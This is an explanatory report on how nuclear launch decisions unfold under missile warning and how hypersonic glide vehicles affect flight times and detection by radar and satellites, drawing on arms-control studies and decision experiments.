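# How hypersonic glide vehicles and artificial intelligence could change nuclear risk

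## How does a missile warning become a decision to launch?

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon and that this escalates into a nuclear war. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. They held about 12,300 in 2025, of which more than 11,800 belonged to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*). Nobody has used one in war since 1945. Most writing on nuclear strategy is about deliberate attack and how to deter it, but a smaller literature, about as old as the long-range missile, is about unplanned nuclear war.

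Two newer technologies bear on that older worry. A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered warhead carrier that a rocket accelerates to more than five times the speed of sound and that then glides and turns within the upper atmosphere. A ballistic missile's warhead instead coasts, mostly through space, on an arc fixed when the rocket burns out. The other technology is artificial intelligence (AI), in the form of software that sorts sensor data, assesses threats or suggests options to commanders. Critics fear that the two together will leave leaders with less time and worse information, while others expect better software to give them more time and better information. Either way, the technologies would affect a short chain of events that begins when a missile leaves its launcher and may end, within half an hour, in an order to fire back.

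Specialists have separate names for the different ways that chain can go wrong. Accidental use is nuclear use caused by a technical fault or a false alarm. If an American president had launched missiles in response to the false warning of 9 November 1979, which came from a training tape left in the warning computers, that would have been accidental use. Unauthorised use is nuclear use without a valid order from those entitled to give it, for example if a submarine's officers bypassed the locks and fired on their own judgement. Inadvertent escalation is movement towards nuclear use caused by actions that the side taking them did not expect to have that effect. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that Russia uses to watch for nuclear missiles. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war, but a more frightened Russian government could have taken the damage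 for the start of a much larger attack.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying how states control their nuclear forces, reports an exercise in which an American headquarters re-sent a practice launch order as a real one. He mentions it in one line of a footnote in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). If a crew had obeyed, the launch would have been both accidental in its cause and legally unauthorised.

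### What satellites and radars detect

Early-warning satellites and radars detect missile launches and track what the missiles release. American satellites carry infra-red sensors, which pick up heat. A long-range missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. In Blair's account, the satellites detect the exhaust plume about one minute after launch and immediately send the data to several command posts. Analysts can tell from the plume where the missiles started, roughly how many there are and which way they are heading. Once the engines stop, sensors built to find hot plumes have little left to follow.

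Ground radars take over later. A radar sends out radio waves and times their echo. Because the waves travel in nearly straight lines, it cannot detect anything below its horizon. A ballistic missile fired from Russia climbs so high that it rises above the horizon of the American radars while still thousands of kilometres away. Blair estimates that this happens 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Computers can then track the individual objects and predict where they will land.

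The United States looks for agreement between infra-red satellites and radar, a principle that officials call dual phenomenology. Using both helps to catch false alarms. For example, sunlight glinting off cloud may fool an infra-red sensor, but it leaves no radar echo. Waiting for both takes time, because the radar evidence arrives many minutes after the satellite evidence. Some weapons may also evade both kinds of sensor. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft) fired from submarines near the American coast to escape detection all the way to their targets.

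The radar chain that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. A government study of the period cast doubt on launching missiles, which cannot be recalled, on that evidence alone. In the early 1970s, infra-red satellites roughly doubled the notice. The extra time also gave leaders a drastic option, launching before the enemy's warheads landed, which became a serious part of American planning in those years, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019).

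### Who may give the order

Nuclear command and control (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president does not need anyone's agreement, and no military or civilian body can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but doubt about an order's lawfulness would more probably lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal.

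In Russia, too, the president decides whether to launch. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff carry communications briefcases like the president's, and outsiders do not know for certain whether the president could act if both of them objected. China places its nuclear forces directly under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. It is not publicly known whether Xi could order a launch without the other members.

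### The American clock

Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy warheads land. Many writers call this "launch on warning," and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff once defined the two terms identically. The purpose is to use missiles in fixed underground silos, whose positions an enemy knows, before they are destroyed. The United States has about 400 of these missiles, called Minuteman, spread across the northern plains.

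Blair's timeline shows how such a launch would unfold if Russia fired a large number of land-based missiles. At minute 1 satellites detect the plumes. By minute 4 warning teams at two headquarters must rate their confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way as none, medium or high. The headquarters are NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's skies, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces. If the rating is medium or high, duty officers spend minutes 4 to 9 finding the president and calling advisers into a conference. By custom they first ask the defence secretary for permission, but if they cannot reach the secretary they go straight to the president. A STRATCOM commander on good terms with the president might simply ring the president's mobile phone.

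From about minute 9 to minute 10, the commander tells the president what the sensors have found, what the options for striking back are, how many Russian civilians each would probably kill, and which one the commander recommends. The president then has until about minute 17 to think, ask questions and choose. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and some ten other senior people may be on the line if they reached a telephone in time, but they speak only if the president asks for their views. Radar confirmation also comes in during these minutes, so the warning teams state their level of confidence before they have radar data, and the president may be halfway through deliberating when this second kind of evidence arrives.

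At minute 17 the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out. An officer there issues a challenge, and the president answers with codes from a card known as the biscuit. Between minutes 18 and 20 the war room sends the launch order, a message about half as long as a tweet, containing the time of launch, the chosen option and the codes that unlock the weapons. It goes directly to the crews of submarines, silos and bombers. The silo crews take two minutes to check it, set their targets and turn their keys. Their missiles launch at staggered times from minute 22 to minute 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

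The other American forces move much more slowly. In Blair's scenario, submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the attack has landed, and bombers release their weapons 8 to 12 hours later. Neither has to fire before the incoming warheads land, as long as an order can still get through. The deadline comes from the wish to use the silo missiles before losing them and the fear that the attack will kill the president or cut communications with the forces.

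### How long the president has

Decision time is the number of minutes a leader has between being told of an attack and the last moment when an order would still take effect before impact. Analysts estimate it by starting with a missile flight time of about 30 minutes and subtracting the time machines and staff need before the leader is told and after the order is given.

On Blair's figures, the president would have between six and 12 minutes to decide whether to launch. The deadline for the order is fairly firm at about minute 17, because the salvo takes five minutes and has to finish by minute 27, the crews need two minutes before that, and the war room needs about three more for the codes and the message. The start is less certain, since the call to the president may come at any time from minute 4 to minute 9. A call at minute 4 and a one-minute briefing leave 12 minutes, while a call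 at minute 9 and a two-minute briefing leave six. Blair's own middle case leaves seven, and the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten.

Some estimates fall outside that range because they measure different things. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis gives the president two or three minutes at best to weigh options, after subtracting the time officials would take to confirm that an attack is real. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, while Blair allows ten minutes for the whole force to get away. On the RAND figure, the president could wait until about minute 20 to decide. The differences come from assumptions about how quickly tired people would answer a telephone, understand a briefing and read out a code, not from disagreements about physics.

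Submarine-launched missiles would leave even less time to decide. A submarine close to the American coast could land warheads in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based missile would take. If carrying out a launch order takes ten minutes, as Blair has it, the order would have to come by minute 5. That is one minute after the warning teams first state their confidence and, on his schedule, several minutes before the STRATCOM commander begins to speak. Even the RAND figure moves the deadline only to minute 8. An orderly launch under attack is hardly possible in that time. Washington and the command posts are more exposed than the silos, which lie far inland, where warheads would take somewhat longer to arrive. In 1968 a history by the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet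 submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

### Riding out an attack

A country can instead ride out the attack, establish what has happened, and then retaliate with its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that survive. For the United States, these are mainly the missiles on submarines at sea, along with bombers that took off in time. A leader who chooses to ride out an attack accepts the loss of the silo missiles and the risk that the chain of command will not survive, but avoids launching nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm.

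American officials have argued for more than sixty years over whether to launch on warning of an attack. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Kennedy, told an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the country would never launch on warning while he held office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, thought the possibility was useful because it made attacking the silos look risky to Moscow, and the Carter administration added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan at the end of the 1970s. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wanted it removed. He thought the sensors were not good enough to confirm that the silos were really under attack, and that the American missiles would in any case hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied.

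Brown's argument concerns what an enemy believes beforehand, whereas Odom was asking what a president should do once a warning arrives. In principle, a country can deter an enemy without ever intending to launch on warning, as long as the enemy cannot be sure of that, and something like this became US policy. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. In its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration similarly kept the capability while denying any dependence on it. But the capability has to be real to create the uncertainty, so crews train for it and the time limit on the president's decision remains. Defenders of the arrangement, whose case the Congressional Research Service also reports, answer that a president may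 always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack from Russia.

Russia appears to rely more heavily on launch under attack, though the evidence is thin. Soviet planners at first rejected it because their warning systems were too poor, and planned instead to retaliate after riding out a strike. Blair argued that as the sensors improved, launch on warning became central to the Soviet and then the Russian posture. The National Security Archive cautions that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented, but notes that President Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggest a posture of striking back on warning. The makeup of Russia's forces also suggests this, because Russia keeps many of its warheads on land and normally has only a few missile submarines at sea, so it stands to lose more by waiting. It also has a system, Perimeter, for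 passing on a launch order if the leadership dies.

For decades China was the clearest example of a state that planned to ride out an attack. Its arsenal was small, it stored most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Since about 2021 China has built roughly 300 new silos in its northern deserts and added early-warning satellites and radars. The Pentagon concludes in its annual reports on Chinese forces that Beijing is moving towards an "early-warning counterstrike", Chinese military writers' term for launch under attack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far China has put this into daily practice.

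### Why fear of attack can cause one

Leaders may also face a choice before anyone has fired, when each side wonders whether the other is about to. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis thinks it would gain by striking first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how it fails, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar left. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same fear, which is a further reason to shoot first.

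Suppose a country would lose S if the enemy struck first, and F if it struck first itself and took whatever retaliation followed. Let p be the chance, as its leaders judge it, that the enemy is about to attack. If they wait, their expected loss is p × S, since they lose nothing if no attack comes. If they strike, they lose F for certain. Striking first looks better once p × S is greater than F, or p is greater than F/S.

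If S is 100 and F is 80, because the enemy could retaliate with most of its force, leaders would have to think an attack more than 80% likely before striking first made sense, even by this cold calculation. If F falls to 40, because a first strike would now destroy much of what the enemy could fire back, the threshold falls to 40%. Leaders who thought an attack 60% likely would then have a reason to strike first that they didn't have before, even though neither side had become more aggressive.

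Fear of attack can escalate because each side treats the other's precautions as evidence that an attack is coming. Suppose two countries each have a threshold of 40% and put the chance of attack at 25%. One moves its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. The other now thinks an attack is 35% likely and sends its bombers into the air. The first country then raises its own estimate to 45%, which is past the threshold, though neither government wanted war at any point. With a threshold of 80%, the same moves would have left both estimates well below it. This is why strategists value the enemy's second-strike forces as well as their own side's. These forces keep F close to S, which keeps the threshold high.

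The model assumes that waiting brings no loss if no attack comes, and that leaders have a definite probability of attack in mind and would act on it. A 40% threshold is far above the probability a sane government would assign to an attack on an ordinary day, so nearly all the danger the model describes arises in crises. More important here, the model includes only two choices, striking first and waiting, and leaves out launch under attack. A government that trusts its warning systems can wait, because if an attack comes it can launch its missiles before they are destroyed. This lowers its expected loss from waiting and raises its threshold for striking first, which is the best stability argument for launch under attack. But the formula leaves out the risk of launching on a false alarm. Such a launch is a first strike, and the country that makes it suffers F when waiting would have brought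 no loss.

### What people do with the minutes

Schelling's arithmetic depends on a leader who compares consequences. To study how people decide in the president's position, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's launch codes. They ran it with Princeton students and with policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to the project's page at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

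In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) described taking part in a session for *The Guardian*. Through a headset, the participant sees the Oval Office, where a muted television carries news of Russian troop movements. A siren sounds, and an officer leads the participant to a lift and down to an underground room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia and that analysts have high confidence in the warning. The missiles are most probably heading for the American silos and would kill an estimated two million Americans. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general appears on a screen, points to a digital clock and warns that the whole silo force will be gone when it reaches zero. The clock read 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger first looked at it.

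The silent military aide then lays out three sheets of paper. The smallest option, a strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. A larger version would kill 10 to 25 million, and the largest, which adds war industries and the Russian leadership, 30 to 45 million. None of the sheets includes the option of not firing. Participants may ask questions and come up with their own response. Borger asked about a cyber attack, learned that nobody could rule one out, and ordered a strike only if the first warheads landed, which amounts to riding out the attack, an option nobody had presented.

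Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most participants up to then had picked an escalatory option and only very few had decided not to respond. The notes to a later podcast interview with Weiner (Riles, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*) put the share who chose to launch nuclear weapons at two-thirds. That leaves a third who did not, which is more than "very few", though Kütt gave no number and was describing only the earlier participants. For *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in a public data archive, with release set for 1 December 2025, so other researchers have the means to settle the count.

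On either account a majority chose to launch. In a seminar summary for the Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers wrote that the results of their one experiment and two controlled observations call into question how far any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making under an incoming strike. The sample does not fully support this conclusion. The participants were students and Washington professionals, not presidents, and people who agree to enter a nuclear simulation may differ from people who do not. Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, paid for much of the work, and Weiner said in Global Zero's release *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that one aim was to raise awareness of the dangers of American policy. The scenario also presented the attack with high confidence, so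 it tells little about how people treat a doubtful warning, which is the situation in most accounts of accidental war. Striking back when one has good reason to think an attack is real is not obviously irrational.

Presidents may not be much better prepared for this decision. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills of it. Other presidents had sometimes joined table-top discussions or sent somebody in their place.

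A launch rate alone also doesn't separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the three sheets of strike options. There is better evidence about the sheets. Weiner later ran a survey experiment, reported in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), in which some respondents saw only strike options and others also saw the words "don't launch". More people declined to fire when the list included that choice. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to launch, which suggests that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought of refusing as an option. The full study, with Kütt and others, was still a manuscript early in 2026, according to the reading list in Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente (*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*).

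*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar sensitivity in a scenario with no time limit or incoming missiles. In it, 2,957 American adults read about a costly ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and two million in others. Support for the strike rose with projected American losses, which ranged from 100 to 40,000 soldiers. When all respondents later saw both strikes alongside the ground war, the smaller strike gained support because it looked mild next to the larger one. This shift, which marketing researchers call the decoy effect, included people who had earlier rejected nuclear use.

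Members of the public who answer an online survey for a small payment are even less like the people who would handle a real alert than Weiner and Kütt's participants were. Kause and colleagues reviewed 256 studies of how people respond to nuclear weapons, described much of the field as scattered, one-off work, and repeated an old call for representative samples instead of easily recruited ones. The online experiments therefore give no usable estimate of how often a president would launch. They do support the narrower finding that the list of options affects the choice, because random assignment makes the groups comparable even when the sample is unrepresentative. In a real alert, military staff would have drawn up that list long before.

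The simulation's clock starts at about 15 minutes, and Borger still had more than 12 when the general pointed to it. On Blair's schedule, a real president would have only about seven minutes left after the briefing.

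## Do hypersonic glide vehicles leave less time to respond?

Many officials expect glide vehicles to leave less time to respond. In February 2019 senators asked General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, how long a Russian glide vehicle would take to hit the United States. He said that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, depending on its design and launch point. Some writers have predicted that gliders would go undetected for so long that leaders would not have time to confirm an attack or decide how to respond.

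These predictions combine a claim about speed with a claim about detection. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) tested both with a computer model of a glider's flight. Cameron Tracy was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group that opposes many new weapons, and David Wright was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their results mostly contradict the popular view on speed, while their findings on detection depend on which sensors the defender has.

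### From launch to impact

A long-range glide vehicle starts out like a ballistic missile, often on the same kind of rocket. Russia mounts its Avangard glider on converted SS-19 missiles. In the boost phase, the rocket burns for a few minutes and drops away. In the ballistic phase, the vehicle coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone. Its path starts to differ from a ballistic missile's at re-entry, because the glider re-enters the upper atmosphere thousands of kilometres short of its target. It then pulls up, losing speed, and settles into a long, nearly level glide before its final dive.

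Like gliders, the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles travel at about 7 kilometres per second, but gliders fly much lower and can turn on the way. Both abilities come from lift, the upward force that air exerts on a body moving through it, and lift always brings drag. The lift-to-drag ratio measures this trade-off. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) uses American flight-test data to estimate a ratio of 2.6 for the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), an experimental glider that the US military flew in 2010 and 2011. Ordinary aircraft flying below the speed of sound can reach 15 to 20 (Wright and Tracy, 2023, *Hypersonic Weapons*).

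The ratio determines how quickly a glider slows down. In level flight its loss of speed each second is approximately

(g ÷ L/D) × (1 − v²/u²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second, every second), L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, v is the glider's speed and u is about 7.9 kilometres per second. At speed u an object would circle the Earth without any lift. The second bracket is therefore the share of the glider's weight that lift has to carry. At 6 kilometres per second that share is 42%, and the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 kilometres per second the share is 86% and the loss is 3.2, twice as much, so drag bites harder as the glider slows. Adding up the losses along the path, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second is down to 3 after a little under 6,000 kilometres. Tracy and Wright's fuller model also has it losing half its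 speed over 6,000 kilometres.

As it slows, the glider has to sink into denser air to get enough lift. In one model, it descends from about 49 kilometres when the glide begins to 37 kilometres by the time its speed has fallen to 3.5 kilometres per second. Turning makes it drop and slow sooner, because the glider rolls so that part of its lift pushes it sideways, which leaves less to hold it up. A detour to avoid a radar therefore delays the glider and may put its target out of range.

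### Three flights on the same rocket

To compare gliders with ballistic missiles fairly, Tracy and Wright modelled every payload with the same mass, 1,000 kilograms, on the same rocket, the Minotaur IV, which had launched the HTV-2. The glider enters its pull-up at 7.1 kilometres per second and leaves it at 6.1. It begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site.

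A ballistic missile usually follows the high arc that needs the least energy to reach a given distance, which can take it more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth. It can also fly a depressed trajectory, a flatter and lower arc that reaches the target sooner, by turning sharply towards the target while its engines are still burning.

A glider arrives sooner than a warhead on the high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory. From the starting point above, the drag formula predicts that a glider takes about 19 minutes to reach a target 6,000 kilometres away and about 28 minutes to reach one at 8,500 kilometres. Standard orbital mechanics predicts roughly 24 and 30 minutes for a warhead on the high arc. The glider's lead shrinks from about five minutes to about two because it has further to fly against drag, while the warhead coasts through space.

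The depressed trajectory's lead over the glider grows with distance for the same reason. Tracy and Wright also understated this lead because they assumed a 1,000-kilogram warhead. Modern nuclear warheads weigh 500 kilograms or less, and with a 500-kilogram load, the ballistic missile they modelled covers 8,500 kilometres in about 21 minutes.

Their glider takes 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States. On Blair's schedule, that would move the deadline for the president's order from minute 17 to about minute 15 and cut the middle estimate of thinking time from seven minutes to five. Gliders aimed at the silos, which lie further inland, would save less time. Losing two minutes matters, but a missile on a depressed trajectory would cut the response time further and requires no new kind of weapon. This comparison assumes that an attacker would be willing to use a depressed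 trajectory, which takes more energy than the high arc to cover the same distance. The warhead also comes in at a shallow angle and loses a good deal of speed in the lower atmosphere.

Tracy and Wright point out that Hyten's figure of 15 minutes describes a weapon launched from much closer. In that time, their glider would cover less than 5,000 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile can also arrive in 15 minutes if the submarine is near enough, so the time is saved by launching from closer. Tracy and Wright also argue that Pentagon officials shaped what Congress and the press believed about these weapons in order to win money for them. The testimony they quote does encourage the wrong comparison, but it is weak evidence of the officials' motives, and the flight times are the same whatever those motives were.

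The Pentagon replied that the model relies on old HTV-2 tests and that newer weapons are different, Breaking Defense (2021) reported. The newer American designs do differ, but the differences have little effect on flight time. After the HTV-2 tests, the United States turned to shorter-range gliders that carry conventional warheads. Its Army and Navy chose a cone-shaped glider with an estimated lift-to-drag ratio of 2.2, which is lower than the HTV-2's. Wright and Tracy found that changing the ratio affects how far these gliders can go but hardly affects how long they take to cover a given distance.

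Even a glider with no drag, holding 6.1 kilometres per second all the way, would take about 25 minutes to reach a target 8,500 kilometres away. That is three minutes less than the real glider takes, but four minutes more than the light warhead on a depressed trajectory. A bigger rocket would make the glider faster, but it would do the same for a ballistic missile.

*Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021), the Union of Concerned Scientists' version of this work for general readers, recommended that the United States slow its purchases of these weapons to match their limited usefulness. Both sides in this dispute have a stake in its outcome, but only one has published its equations.

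### Radar and the curve of the Earth

The claim about late detection is much stronger where radar is concerned. How far away a radar's horizon lies depends on how high the object flies. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h is the object's altitude, the object comes into view at a ground distance of

R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

with the angle in radians. For a glider at 40 kilometres this works out at about 700 kilometres. For a ballistic warhead at 1,000 kilometres it is about 3,400.

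A radar beside a target 8,100 kilometres from the launch site would detect the glider 700 kilometres away and the ballistic warhead 3,400 kilometres away. The glider, moving at about 4 kilometres per second near the end of its flight, would arrive in about three minutes. The warhead averages about 5 kilometres per second over the ground on its way down, so it would take a little over 11. Anyone relying on that radar alone would have about eight minutes less warning of the glider.

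Real radars do somewhat worse against gliders because operators point the beam a few degrees above the horizon to avoid echoes from the ground, which can drown out a faint target. In an online supplement to the 2015 paper, Acton accounted for this and for the slight bending of radio waves by the air, which helps the radar, and calculated a practical detection distance of 400 to 600 kilometres. More transmitter power would not increase this distance, because geometry limits it.

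A defender can gain warning time by putting radars well forward of what it wants to protect. The United States has warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which would detect a glider earlier if it passed close to one of them. But the glider would drop below that radar's horizon after a few minutes, whereas the same radar could track a ballistic warhead for thousands of kilometres.

### Heat

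A glider that radar misses is still conspicuous in infra-red. Its rocket produces the same plume as any other large missile, so infra-red satellites detect the launch just as early. The glider then heats up as it moves through the air. Tracy and Wright calculated that the upper surface of a glider moving at 5.4 kilometres per second reaches roughly 1,300 to 1,950 kelvin (1,000 to 1,700 degrees Celsius). A ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and glows far more faintly.

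They then compared the glider's brightness with what American satellites can detect. Brightness here is measured in kilowatts per steradian, the power an object emits in a given direction. The older satellites, the Defense Support Program (DSP), date from the 1970s and routinely detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. Other physicists had used the brightness of those missiles to estimate that DSP needs about 20 kilowatts per steradian in the narrow band of wavelengths it watches. A glider that starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second stays above that level for 19 minutes, during which it covers about three-quarters of its maximum glide distance. The glide from western Russia to the eastern United States lasts only about 15 minutes, so on these figures the glider would stay bright enough for DSP to detect throughout.

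The newer satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), could follow the glide vehicle until it slowed to about 1.6 kilometres per second, which is nearly the whole glide even at the longest ranges. That result is less certain because the real sensitivity of SBIRS is secret. Tracy and Wright instead used figures from a 2004 American Physical Society study for a hypothetical similar system built from commercial technology.

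The older DSP satellites sit above the equator and view the polar regions from the side, where a flat glider may appear up to half as bright. The shortest path from Russia to the United States crosses the Arctic, so the 19-minute figure is too optimistic for the most important route. Tracy and Wright acknowledge that DSP might lose the glider until it came further south. SBIRS should not have this problem because it also has sensors on stretched orbits that pass high over the north.

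Pentagon officials are more pessimistic. The under secretary for research and engineering said in 2020 that hypersonic missiles are at least 20 times dimmer than the targets SBIRS can track. Tracy and Wright object that this compares a glider with a rocket plume, which gives off more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian, and that it should be compared with the faintest thing the sensor can detect. A twentieth of 1,000 is 50, which is above both thresholds. Their calculations agree with independent Chinese modelling of glider temperatures and brightness to within about 10% in the main infra-red bands. But these are all calculations, and there is no public record of a satellite following a long-range glider to settle the question. A satellite that can detect a glider may not have software that can recognise it as one and keep tracking it.

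The United States would get its first warning at almost the same moment whether the incoming weapon glides or not. The bigger change is in the evidence the president would have when deciding whether to launch. Radar confirms a ballistic attack before the deadline for a launch order, but it might not confirm a glider attack until the last few minutes, after that deadline. A president who wanted to fire before impact would have to rely on infra-red satellite evidence alone, without radar to catch the satellites' mistakes.

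### Defenders that lose the most warning

States without good satellites lose far more time to respond. Acton's supplement gives the clearest estimates, for two hypothetical American attacks on central China with conventional warheads. In one, a glider like the HTV-2 flies 11,000 kilometres from California. In the other, a submarine 3,500 kilometres away in the Pacific launches a smaller glider that begins its glide at 3.2 kilometres per second. Acton assumed the defender's radar was 500 kilometres in front of the target.

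| What the defender relies on | Warning of the 11,000 km attack | Warning of the 3,500 km attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites that detect the launch | 37 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Early-warning radar | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Air-defence radar | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

The satellite figures equal the full flight times because satellites detect the rocket plume almost immediately after launch. Radar warning does not depend on how far the glider has flown, because both gliders come into view about 1,000 kilometres from the target and are moving at similar speeds by then. The air-defence radar gives less warning because it is less powerful, and Acton estimated that it would detect such a small target at only about 100 kilometres. If the early-warning radar were beside the target instead of 500 kilometres forward, its warning would fall from seven minutes to three or four.

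Acton concluded that an opponent with only radar would probably get no useful warning of a glider attack. In 2015 most of the world was in that position, because only the United States had working launch-detection satellites. Russia's had all failed, and China's were still in development. Both countries have since put early-warning satellites into orbit, which gives them more warning, though nobody outside their governments knows how much.

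Theodore Postol, a physicist who has studied Russian warning systems for decades, thinks Russia's missile warning has not improved much. In a set of slides, Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an attack by American submarine missiles, between a third and a quarter of what American leaders would have. He also argued that Russia's new satellites can detect a missile only once it rises above the edge of the Earth and appears against dark space. If so, they watch only chosen areas and could miss launches elsewhere. He infers this partly from the satellites' stretched orbits, but orbits alone do not prove it, since some SBIRS sensors that look down at the Earth's surface also fly on stretched orbits. If Postol is right, a glider launched from an area the satellites do not cover could cut Russia's warning from seven or eight minutes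 to about three.

Warning time also depends on the missile's range. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a RAND Corporation study of missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres. A radar at the target would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about six minutes before. Six minutes is longer than the three in the intercontinental example because shorter-range gliders are slower and take longer to cross the last several hundred kilometres.

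China's DF-17 is a shorter-range missile that carries a glider about 1,200 kilometres. A ballistic missile of that range climbs to some 300 kilometres, so a radar at the target would detect it two or three minutes after launch. Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider flies at an altitude of 28 kilometres at five times the speed of sound and 38 kilometres at ten times. At those altitudes, the glider would be above the radar's horizon only for the last 600 to 700 kilometres, which it would cross in four to seven minutes.

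These weapons are also harder for satellites to track. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider becomes too dim for DSP satellites to detect below about 11 times the speed of sound, and many regional gliders never go much faster than that. The older DSP satellites would detect the rocket and then probably lose the glider, while newer satellites might follow it for most of its flight.

Gliders are not always the fastest option, even at regional ranges. Wright and Tracy compared them with ballistic missiles that fly a depressed trajectory and carry a warhead able to steer in its final descent. They found that the steerable warhead outperformed the glider in many cases, depending on the mission, the launcher and the defences it had to get past. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, a later paper, finds that these missiles, which use engines to keep up their speed within the atmosphere, take longer than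 gliders over the same distance because their fuel limits them to the lower end of hypersonic speeds. Some weapons that the press calls hypersonic are not gliders, such as Russia's Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and its Tsirkon, a cruise missile.

Countries that receive launch warnings from American satellites, such as Japan and the NATO allies, lose less warning time than these radar figures suggest. The loss is greater for states that have to rely on their own ground radars, and Acton gives North Korea as an example. India and Pakistan have no known early-warning satellites, and they are so close together that even an ordinary ballistic missile leaves only minutes to respond.

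### Attacks from an unexpected direction

A radar also has to face the right way. The long-range radars the United States built in the 1960s faced north, because ballistic missiles from the Soviet Union would come over the Arctic. In the same decade, the Soviet Union developed a weapon that could take the longer route and arrive from the south. It was called a fractional orbital bombardment system because its warhead goes into orbit and brakes out of it before completing a full circuit.

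In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested something similar that August, with a glider on board. In the podcast *A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System with a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (Stein, Lewis and LaFoy, 2021), three arms-control specialists went through the report line by line. The newspaper's unnamed sources said a rocket carried the glider through low orbit around the globe, and the glider then descended towards its target and missed by about two dozen miles (nearly 40 kilometres). Two of the sources called China's progress astounding. Beijing replied that it had carried out a routine test of a reusable space vehicle.

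The denial doesn't settle whether the test was of a weapon. Aaron Stein, one of the hosts, pointed out that the American space shuttle was itself a hypersonic glider, so a reusable spacecraft and a glide weapon could fly much the same test. Jeffrey Lewis complained that the report's focus on the word "hypersonic" could lead readers to miss the more important part, the orbit. A miss of 40 kilometres would leave a missile silo unharmed, though a first test is weak evidence of how accurate a finished weapon would be.

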